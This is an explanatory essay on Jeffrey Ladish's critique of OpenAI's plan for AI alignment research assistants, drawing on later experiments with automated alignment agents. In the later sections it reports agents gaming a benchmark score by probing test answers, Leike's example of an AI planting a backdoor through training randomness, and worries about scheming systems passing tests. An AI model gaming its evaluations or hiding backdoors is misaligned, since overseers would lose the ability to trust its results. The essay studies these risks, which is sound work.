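# Jeffrey Ladish on whether OpenAI's plan for AI alignment research assistants is net-positive

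## OpenAI's 2022 plan and Jan Leike's case for it

On 24 August 2022 OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT three months later, published *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a short account of how it meant to make very advanced AI safe. Jan Leike, the head of its alignment team, wrote it with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They proposed to build AI systems that could do AI safety research and, over time, to hand nearly all of that research over to those systems. Leike had proposed the core idea in a blog post that March, and in December he defended it at length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). In March 2023 Jeffrey Ladish replied on the forum LessWrong with *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* (2023). Ladish had helped the rival AI company Anthropic set up its information security, and he later became director of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous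 abilities in AI systems. He thanked Leike's team for making its arguments public, then asked whether AI research assistants would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe.

Alignment, in this debate, means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, whether or not it makes them safer. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. In the same month as OpenAI's plan, Richard Ngo (2022) argued in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* that AGI might surpass people at many important tasks within decades, and that without substantial action to prevent it, such systems would likely pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. Leike, Schulman and Wu likewise wrote that unaligned AGI could pose substantial risks to humanity, and that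 alignment might be hard enough to need everyone working on it together.

### From human feedback to automated research

OpenAI's plan centers on the training signal, meaning the scores or corrections from which a model learns. If people can keep supplying an accurate signal as models become more capable, developers have a way to keep those models in line with human intent. The three left aside the question of whose intent that should be. Their plan relies on three methods, each meant to take over where the previous one stops working: human feedback, AI help for the people giving the feedback, and AI that does alignment research.

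Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was already OpenAI's main technique for the language models it sold. A language model is first trained to predict text. People then compare its answers and mark the better ones, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so people need to judge only a sample of the answers. Leike counted about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes for InstructGPT, the family of models that OpenAI trained this way from GPT-3 and similar models.

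In 2022, people preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary pretrained model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Leike wrote that he would have been amazed even if the improvement had only matched a fivefold increase in size. When he first worked on RLHF, with agents playing Atari games, he thought it reasonably likely that the method would not work at all.

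But a preference score measures what raters like, which falls short of alignment. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks. It also reported that some customers found InstructGPT less creative than the models it came from. The experiment established that developers could shift a large model's behavior cheaply. Leike wrote that aligning current systems was the easy version of the problem, and that success there did not rule out failure on the hard version.

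Training on human feedback also depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. They can do this for a short answer, but less well for a scientific paper or a large body of code. When the work is too hard for them to judge well, a model trained on their approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Leike, Schulman and Wu therefore wanted to train AI systems to help people judge the outputs of other AI systems, an approach called recursive reward modeling. For instance, people can rate a summary of a book they have not read by using a model's summaries of its chapters. Better judgments improve the training signal, which produces more capable systems, including more capable helpers for the next round of judging.

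OpenAI tested this kind of help by training a model to write critical comments on its own outputs in a summarization task. People who had the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The gain held even for summaries that other people had deliberately written to be wrong but look plausible. Leike called this result surprisingly strong because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people.

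When raters miss things on an easy task, a helper has plenty left to find, and Leike acknowledged that his labelers might not have been very careful. The method is meant for work too hard for people to judge unaided, and this experiment did not test it on such work.

Nobody had a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and Leike, Schulman and Wu thought that finding one was likely to be very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the work of such systems, which would also help make their own successors better aligned. Language models seemed well suited to this because they already held a great deal of knowledge about human values from reading the internet, they did not pursue goals of their own "out of the box",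 and many research tasks come down to text or code. Leike contrasted this with the route to AGI that had seemed likely a few years earlier, in which developers would train agents from scratch to survive and win in games, and would then have to teach them from nothing what people care about. OpenAI acknowledged that no model in 2022 was good enough to do this research.

### The alignment MVP

Leike called the system he wanted an alignment MVP, after the software term "minimal viable product", meaning the simplest version of a product that is useful at all. His argument across the posts of March and December 2022 is roughly as follows.

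1. A once-and-for-all solution to alignment may lie beyond what people can find by themselves.
2. People do not have to find it. They need only build a system that is aligned enough, and able enough, to speed up alignment research.
3. Such a system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work much faster than they do and try many things in parallel.
4. Checking an alignment idea is easier than coming up with one, so people can supervise the system's work without being able to match its output.
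5. Alignment research has more promising projects than people to carry them out. Automation would let an organization turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress.
6. The system can then help align a more capable successor, and so on, until the process arrives at a full solution if there is one.

Leike's case depends mostly on the claim about checking. He asked what the best of a hundred alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. A million ideas are useful only to the extent that somebody can pick out the good ones, and a reviewer who is easy to fool will do worse with a bigger pile because it will contain more convincing mistakes. Leike supported the claim with examples ranging from formal mathematics to academic peer review, but granted that none of them proves it for alignment research.

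The point about talent and computing power remains a good reason for urgency. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI labor will massively accelerate AI development while safety work still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce. He thinks automated alignment research could fail in many ways, but that people should try extremely hard to make it work. OpenAI acted on a similar judgment in July 2023, when it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence, as Leike told the podcast AXRP in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In the March 2022 post, which Ladish quotes, Leike had already granted that a system very similar to the MVP might speed up AI in general more than it sped up alignment, though he expected that kind of automation to arrive regardless.

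### Why a research system might be easier to align

In December Leike gave several reasons to think the MVP would be easier to align than a general-purpose agent that acts in the world as a chief executive does. The MVP would only need to be partly aligned. It could fail to mention some flaws in a proposal as long as people had another way to find them, and people would have to distrust its work anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. It could also be narrow, better than people in a few fields and worse in most others. Developers might start with a general language model and deliberately damage its knowledge of subjects it did not need.

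Safeguards would be simpler too. Developers could keep the system off the internet, limit its contact with people and stop it from running arbitrary code. Leike thought these limits would widen the safety margin for a while, though they would not contain a very smart system that tried to break out. The system would also not need to set its own goals, pursue anything over a long period or carry memories between tasks. Finally, a research system used inside a laboratory would not have to compete with cheaper, less aligned products, so its developers could accept a higher alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one.

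Most of these are choices about how to build the system, and they help only as long as the developer sticks to them. Some are also hard to reconcile with Leike's account of the job. In the same essay, he described his team's daily work as mostly ordinary machine-learning research: looking at data, writing code, training models, and looking at plots. A system without permission to run code can suggest an experiment and draft the program for it, but a person still has to read and run the program, which takes up the human time that was scarce to begin with. The list is more convincing for theoretical work, where the product is an argument or a proof.

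Leike said the research system's output calls for more care than that of other AI because it would presumably shape the design of the next generation of AI, and a misaligned system could use it to try to gain power over people. He therefore wanted intense scrutiny of the research, and he put the burden of proof on whoever says a new system is aligned enough.

### The limits OpenAI admitted

Leike, Schulman and Wu ended the August plan with a list of ways it might fall short. They wrote that it gave too little weight to robustness and interpretability research, and that OpenAI was underinvesting in both. Robustness means keeping a system's behavior reliable under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Using AI to help with evaluation might amplify the AI's own subtle biases and vulnerabilities. Aligning AGI would probably involve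 very different problems from aligning InstructGPT, and if AI progress came in sudden jumps, most of the lessons from current models might not be directly useful. The hardest part of alignment might also be unrelated to the training signal, though they thought a good signal would be necessary even then.

Finally, OpenAI admitted that the weakest model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous unless it had been properly aligned. In that case, OpenAI would get little help from its own systems. The plan depends on there being a stretch of AI progress in which models are useful to alignment researchers and a failure to align them fully is still survivable. OpenAI gave no estimate of how long that stretch would be, or whether it exists.

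Leike returned to the point in December. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, and others close to them believe that good alignment research takes strong, creative planning toward goals, and that a system with this ability will also find ways to seek power. Leike thought much weaker systems could clearly help with his team's kind of research, and that OpenAI could show this by experiment. His example was a theorem prover, which would speed up any alignment work that relies on formal mathematics. Nobody would have to trust the prover, because a simple program can check every proof it produces.

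In *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), a critic who posts as Akash accepted Leike's example but pointed out that somebody must first identify a useful line of research, develop it until it can take mathematical form, and write down a precise statement to prove. A system that proposed new research agendas or methods would take over those steps, and Akash saw no guarantee that such a system would be safe. This seems right, because Leike's example shows that AI can safely give one narrow kind of help, while his larger hope, to off-load nearly all the intellectual labor of alignment, depends on the other kinds.

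### The first reception

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the inventors of RLHF, commented on Leike's March post that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research oneself. He still wanted people to do plenty of alignment research, for four reasons. AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment. People without deep knowledge of the subject might not recognize progress made by AI. Some work has to be done in a long sequence of steps, which a sudden supply of labor at the end can't shorten. And if alignment can't be solved, it would be useful to find that out early.

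Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI thought the approach was wrong, describing it as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan, and their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their position. They thought that writing a plan forces an AI developer to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and notice when new evidence undermines them. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too; Yudkowsky had the impression that neither had one. They also asked readers to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before MIRI's pair published theirs, hoping the readers' criticisms would make theirs unnecessary.

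Akash's critique, from December 2022, was one response to that request and took about a week to produce. Akash liked much of what Leike had written, including the modest goal and the rule about the burden of proof, and then broke the plan into six steps that would all have to succeed. Akash thought OpenAI had said enough about building the assistant, but rated the plan for evaluating its proposals "unclear" because the measures Leike mentioned seemed unlikely to catch problems such as deception that may appear only in very capable systems. Akash found nothing on how to decide when a more powerful assistant is safe to build, how to use AI to end the period of acute danger, or how humanity should choose the future it wants.

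The complaint about humanity's future is a little unfair, because the document expressly set such questions aside. The missing rule for scaling up is more serious, since the plan has each generation of AI help align a stronger one, and somebody must decide each time whether to go ahead. The remaining step was to use the assistant for alignment research while holding back capabilities research. Akash rated OpenAI's treatment of this step inadequate because the company had said what it wanted the assistant for, but not how it would slow its capabilities work if necessary.

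## Ladish's main argument: assistants would speed up capabilities more than safety

Ladish's main worry in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, much like Akash's, was that AI research assistants would speed up capabilities work. He agreed with Leike that alignment and capabilities research overlap, and that some capabilities advances would help with alignment, but he thought the overlap made the problem worse. He wrote "AI research assistant" instead of "alignment research assistant" because he thought it highly unlikely that anyone could build a tool that helped with alignment but not with AI research in general.

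### The argument

Ladish didn't number his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. A tool that is useful for alignment research will be useful for AI research generally.
2. Unaligned AGI is far easier to build than aligned AGI, and developers may end up with an unaligned system even when they are trying hard to avoid it.
3. So the tool will probably do more for AGI development than for safety.
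4. Product incentives will push a company to use the tool for everything, including AGI development.
5. So, by default, assistants are likely to bring dangerous systems closer before anyone has solved alignment.

Ladish gave the example of an assistant that helps OpenAI's alignment team with hard problems in interpretability. He would welcome that, but he wanted to know whether the same model could speed up AGI development in the rest of the company, by how much, and whether the company would use it that way.

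Ladish added in a footnote that some of the discoveries needed to align AGI may also make AGI easier to build, a problem he thought was probably even worse. Alignment research can therefore reduce safety if its results spread. RLHF is a plausible example, since it gave OpenAI some control over its models' behavior and also made them much better products.

Ladish conceded that a tool could speed up capabilities more than alignment and still be net-positive, depending on what the subproblems of alignment turn out to be like. But he had a hard time imagining how, and cited Nate Soares's point that some necessary alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time.

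Soares had made the point with a toy model in *a note about differential technological development* (2022). In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which extra people can't shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, the slow pieces finish with a year to spare. If research brings AGI two years closer, it arrives a year before they are done, even if that research delivers all 900 of the other person-years. Soares thought the slow part was mostly theoretical work that needs the right concepts, and that observing how existing models behave is easier to divide among many people.

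Some readers doubted that the slow part was necessary. One suggested that a working "craft" of alignment, without a full theory, might be good enough for systems about as capable as people, which could then help align the next ones. This is close to Leike's own plan. Another noted that engineering speeds up greatly when many people work on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment is still very far from being a well-specified engineering problem. A third asked what the same model would look like for building unaligned AGI.

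### A worked example

That last question matters because AGI development may also face delays. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from Ladish or Leike. Alignment needs 12 years of research. AGI needs 10 years, with 4 spent on research and 6 spent waiting for enough computing power. Without assistants, AGI arrives two years before anyone can align it.

Now suppose assistants make alignment research 3 times as fast and capabilities research 4 times as fast, but don't shorten the wait. Alignment then takes 12 ÷ 3 = 4 years, and AGI takes 6 + 4 ÷ 4 = 7 years. Alignment is finished three years before AGI, even though capabilities research sped up more, because assistants could shorten all of the alignment work but less than half of the path to AGI.

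If 6 of the 12 alignment years are fixed, like Soares's slow pieces, alignment takes 6 + 6 ÷ 3 = 8 years and finishes one year too late. Without the assistants it would have finished two years too late, so they didn't cause the loss. Assistants do harm in this model only if they turn a win into a loss or shorten a lead that safety needed. That can happen if alignment would take only 9 years without them but 7 of those years are fixed.

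| Case | Alignment ready | AGI arrives | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years of alignment work, no assistants | 12 years | 10 years | AGI, by 2 years |
| The same, with assistants | 4 years | 7 years | Alignment, by 3 years |
| The same, but 6 alignment years are fixed | 8 years | 7 years | AGI, by 1 year |
| 9 years of alignment work, no assistants | 9 years | 10 years | Alignment, by 1 year |
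| The same, with assistants, but 7 alignment years are fixed | 7 years 8 months | 7 years | AGI, by 8 months |

Early speed-ups were much smaller than these. In early 2026, the essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If both kinds of research go 1.6 times faster and none of the alignment work takes a fixed number of years, alignment takes 7.5 years and AGI takes 8.5, so even a modest, equal speed-up can change which comes first.

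The speed-ups may also not stay constant. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Simon Lermen (2026) models an automated researcher's ability as growing in proportion to its current level, which makes growth exponential. The model assumes that automated research overcomes bottlenecks such as slow experiments and limited hardware. The six years of waiting in the example represent such a bottleneck, so the outcome depends heavily on how long it lasts.

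### Whether harder means helped less

In the third step of his argument, Ladish wrote that because aligned AGI is likely much harder to build, it would be quite surprising if an assistant helped safety research more than AGI development. This doesn't follow, because an assistant can help more with the harder of two tasks. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is harder for most people than choosing a birthday present, but a computer helps far more with the multiplication.

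Whether assistants would speed up capabilities more than alignment depends on why alignment is harder. They could help with alignment at least as much if it simply takes more work of the same kind, but they will probably help less if it is harder because nobody can measure success or because it needs ideas nobody has had yet.

The second explanation is probably at least partly true. Lermen argues that automation favors capabilities because benchmarks for code, mathematics and reasoning give an automated researcher a score to improve. The best publicly reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from around 20% at its release in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers mostly lack such scores, because properties like honesty and not seeking power are hard to define, let alone measure. They also face conceptual questions that capabilities researchers can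 ignore, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work. He thinks the abilities needed to automate alignment experiments overlap very heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research, which supports Ladish's first premise. Conceptual work, including choosing what to measure, is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. So Ladish may well be right that assistants would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, but the difficulty of the goal is a poor reason for thinking so. As the example shows, a larger speed-up for capabilities research also doesn't determine whether it finishes before safety research.

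### Two ways out

Ladish named two ways to avoid the default outcome. OpenAI could try to build a system better at alignment research than at capabilities research, or it could build one that is better at capabilities research and use it only for alignment.

A tool specialized for alignment research could still speed up capabilities research, because the two overlap. Leike's theorem prover is perhaps the best candidate, since capabilities researchers make little use of formal proofs, but most of the alignment research that Leike's own team was doing made little use of them either. Cotton-Barratt would work on automating conceptual research, for instance by collecting training data for it and building benchmarks that reward it. He thinks this is likely good on the whole, but calls it "somewhat fraught" because it also contributes to some dangerous technologies.

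Reserving the tool for alignment research might work if OpenAI carried out the policy well, but Ladish thought that would take significant security and operational competence. The company would have to protect the model from theft and keep it from its own product and capabilities teams, even as competitors caught up. If this was OpenAI's plan, Ladish wanted the company to say so. The policy also comes late, because the company has to do capabilities research to build the tool, and other developers may copy its methods.

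Ladish inferred that Leike must be counting on either the alignment tax being very small, or OpenAI having a large lead and the discipline to hold off on AGI until it had an adequate approach to alignment. He found this "surprisingly optimistic".

### Leike's replies

Ladish's post answers only Leike's March 2022 reply. In it, Leike said that automation would probably arrive regardless, in which case work on an alignment MVP would not change the overall rate of AI progress. Leike had already given a fuller set of replies in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* when Ladish wrote his post. Ladish linked to Leike's further writing and said he would like to respond to the remaining counterarguments but had run out of time that week.

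Leike repeated in December that automation would happen anyway, because he found it very hard to believe that machine-learning researchers wouldn't try it as soon as it became feasible. That forecast has held up. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026).

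It is less clear how much of that gain comes from AI assistance. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested that the gain could instead come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, possibly because it adopted the same kind of training later.

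Even if somebody will eventually automate research, OpenAI still has to decide whether to help make it happen sooner. In the last case in the table, the assistants do harm by bringing AGI forward three years, even if someone would have built them eventually. Ladish made the same complaint about the March version, which he thought never explained why this outcome was acceptable. The excuse that it will happen anyway is also weaker for a leading developer than for a small one, because a leading developer's decisions affect when it happens.

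Leike next argued that a company can't quickly turn its product engineers into alignment researchers, but once AI does much of the research, the company can move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever its alignment techniques prove inadequate. He thought requesting more resources was much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. He also expected every AGI developer to want its AI aligned with its own aims, and therefore to invest more in alignment as doing so became easier.

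This is a real advantage, and Ladish's argument leaves it out. But a lab can move computing power to capabilities just as easily, so someone with authority has to direct it to alignment. More computing power also does little for the slow parts of alignment research that Soares describes. And if colleagues won't stop working on capabilities, more alignment research helps only if it stays ahead of their work.

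Commenters on Ladish's post discussed Leike's remark about colleagues. One offered a pessimistic reading, without fully believing it, in which most people at OpenAI cared little about alignment and the alignment team had little say over the company's speed or direction. The team might then build tools for automating alignment research to be ready if the company's culture changed, for example after an alarming incident. The commenter thought this was a bad plan in general but perhaps among the best available to someone already inside OpenAI, and quoted Leike's remark as possible evidence for this reading. Another commenter called the remark "pretty worrying" and said that a team without the support to stop particular projects was even more reason for pessimism. Both were speculating about OpenAI from a few sentences by Leike, but they were right that his second reply depends on who controls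 the resources.

Outsiders could check some of this if companies published how they use their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it, and gives a snapshot of all three for Anthropic. The company also plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. A breakdown of computing use can show whether a company moved resources, but not how good its alignment work was.

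Leike also argued that developers could choose tasks that favor alignment. The field had yet to settle its basic concepts, so help with those would benefit alignment more than ordinary machine learning. Choosing better projects could also make his team much more effective, even if AI automated none of its engineering. But he added that setting priorities was the task he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt. The tasks that best address Ladish's objection are therefore among those that require the most trust in the assistant.

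Alignment tasks that are easier to measure require less trust, and by 2026 AI agents were doing well on some of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception and flattery, that already had public benchmarks. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small computing budget. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents trained.

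Eight hours is a short time for research, so the comparison probably favors the agents. Still, the result is evidence against any claim that assistants can do nothing substantial for alignment. It also fits Ladish's first premise, because an agent that can train a model to score better on a safety benchmark has most of the skills needed to do the same for a coding benchmark. The LessWrong writer frmsaul concludes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026) that the safety community should build more of its own benchmarks, because AI companies are already automating the capabilities tasks that are easy to score. Even with more benchmarks, people would still have to decide which safety scores are worth raising.

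Leike's last reply was that computing power drives AI progress more than research does, so automating research would speed up capabilities less than one might fear. He cited past trends in which the computing power used in AI doubled every 3.4 months and efficiency doubled every 16 months. At those rates, computing power accounts for about 82% of the combined growth. Leike himself gave the argument little weight, because the trend might not continue and somebody might discover a much better architecture.

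He was right to be cautious. Lermen cites newer estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight. On those figures, computing power accounts for only about 53% of the combined gain. The comparison is rough because total capacity differs from the computing used to train models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

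If Kaplan is right, the wait for computing power that let safety work finish first in the worked example may be much shorter in reality. If only 2 of the 10 years to AGI were spent waiting and the other 8 on research, AGI would take 2 + 8 ÷ 4 = 4 years with the same assistants. Safety work would then finish at the same time as AGI arrives, instead of three years earlier. With no wait at all, AGI would arrive after two and a half years, before the safety work was done.

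Computing power still matters, though. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The effects of computing power and better algorithms are also hard to separate. Tom Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. So an automated researcher may still have to wait for chips, but Leike's fourth reply is no longer very reassuring.

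### Building an assistant and using one

Ladish objected mainly to building research assistants that otherwise would not exist or would arrive later. He agreed that if such assistants were already greatly speeding up AI progress, "we might as well try to use them for alignment". He also thought using them for alignment research was generally a good idea, as long as people managed the risks carefully.

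This makes his argument less relevant to an alignment researcher in 2026 than to OpenAI in 2022. Companies now use AI throughout their research, and a safety team that refuses to do so slows its own work without slowing anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt similarly sees little need to hurry the automation of alignment experiments, since progress in capabilities will bring it anyway. He would work instead on what those experiments should measure. But Ladish's objection still applies when a company that already has one assistant is deciding whether to build a more capable one.

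## Whether people can judge AI-made alignment research, and whether tests reveal a misaligned system

Ladish agreed with OpenAI that checking alignment research is probably easier than producing it, but in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* he argued that checking is still too hard for OpenAI to rely mainly on AI assistants. He also worried that a dangerous system could pass every test its developers gave it.

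### Ladish's doubts about checking

His evidence was that experts disagree. He listed ten pieces of alignment research, five theoretical and five experimental, and invited readers to pick the promising ones and guess what others would pick. The list included theoretical work on corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, and OpenAI's InstructGPT. He expected alignment researchers to give quite different answers. They disagreed even about how much RLHF had done for alignment.

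Leike had already admitted that the best available sign of progress in conceptual work is whether other researchers think any has been made, and that they mostly disagree. He preferred to build real systems, measure them and improve them step by step. Ladish replied that this would not help if the easily measured problems are not the ones that matter. Many problems with corrigibility, for example, are likely to appear only in systems that are already fairly dangerous. He wanted OpenAI to specify what kinds of research it expected assistants to produce and how it would evaluate them.

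Ladish also expected AI to surpass people soon after it could help with a science that still lacks its basic concepts. Aligning AGI probably requires an understanding of human values, skill in frontier machine learning, and a way to deal with a system that may be working against its overseers. An assistant that could help with all of these would be very close to AGI.

This is a good argument against waiting for one assistant that can do everything, but a weaker one against Leike's plan, in which AI takes over the work piece by piece. In January 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and reading most of the transcripts they used to study model behavior. He did not consider the models of the time really superhuman. So AI provided substantial help before it reached that level, but mostly with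 engineering and routine analysis, while Ladish's argument is about the parts that are hardest to hand over.

### Leike's case that checking is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike took his main evidence about research from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce. Four three-hour reviews take 12 hours, or about a hundredth of the effort. Yet review committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and they agreed on accepting the highest-rated papers 94% of the time. For comparison, people who rated ordinary model answers for OpenAI agreed with one another about 70–80% of the time.

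The 77% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most papers. Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistake. Leike claimed only that checking is easier than writing when the goal is to get a paper into NeurIPS, and he left open whether those papers advance human knowledge.

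His better argument was that people need to be able to check alignment research even if they do all of it themselves. If checking research were as hard as producing it, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AGI developer would have to find the solution again. But as Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, people judging a colleague's paper often also have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They may have much less such evidence about an AI, so they have to inspect its output more closely.

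Leike made an exception for work designed to mislead. His example was a backdoor, a hidden behavior that somebody can trigger later. An AI system could plant one in a new model just by manipulating the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would approve the code. Reviewers also lose their most useful check, running the code, if they suspect that it is too dangerous to run. In that case, Leike wrote, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

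### Agents with a score to raise

By 2026 researchers could test some of this on real agents. That April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. The weaker model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI smarter than themselves.

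They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", (S − W) ÷ (C − W), where W is the weak teacher's score, S is the student's score when trained by that teacher, and C is the student's score when trained on correct answers. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered at most 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents progressed faster when each started from a different, loosely described idea. Otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches.

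The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in a small experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had set it up poorly, but the high score in the small experiment was not enough to show the method would be useful in practice.

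Wen and colleagues wrote that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing such solutions would have. This supports Leike's claim, though they did not report measuring the time saved. The solutions were also still understandable, and each came with a score. The team expects agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify.

The score needed checking because the agents cheated. An agent could learn the answer to a test question by changing its prediction for that question alone, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

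Chen and colleagues took more precautions that August, in the experiment where agents reduced ten alignment failures. The agents never saw the test questions, the researchers kept an extra benchmark hidden, and a separate AI monitor had to approve the code before each run. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For deception, the average was 85%, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

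Those proposals came from some of the 28 experienced researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, they started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

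The experiment cannot show whether people can recognize good alignment research, because Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to judge the work. They chose these problems partly because benchmarks could score them. Their agents had no score to improve for failures that nobody yet knew how to measure.

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so they could detect only large drops. All ten reported methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell with every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five.

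### Errors that reviewers miss

Many alignment tasks have no such score. Leike calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear test of success, so judging it takes expertise and taste. In *Alignment is not solved*, he admitted that his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. The team's best guess was that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers, so its techniques had little to improve.

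He did not think this ruled out automating alignment research. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, and might write detailed grading rules for others. Models with poor taste could also try many ideas, then repeat the most interesting experiments several times to confirm the results.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that assistants could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no assistant is trying to deceive anyone. Before handing work to a new system, its developers need to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. To do this, they have to decide how much each experiment should change their estimate and then combine all the results. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic mistakes at both steps.

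Other sciences correct such mistakes over time. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance, because a system wrongly judged safe could be in use before anyone notices the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes. Training an agent on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

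The agents' mistakes may also be correlated. For example, suppose the developers initially think a new system is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if it is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, against scheming, and the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. But if all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is one in three. The developers could wrongly treat the papers as independent even if no single paper contained an error.

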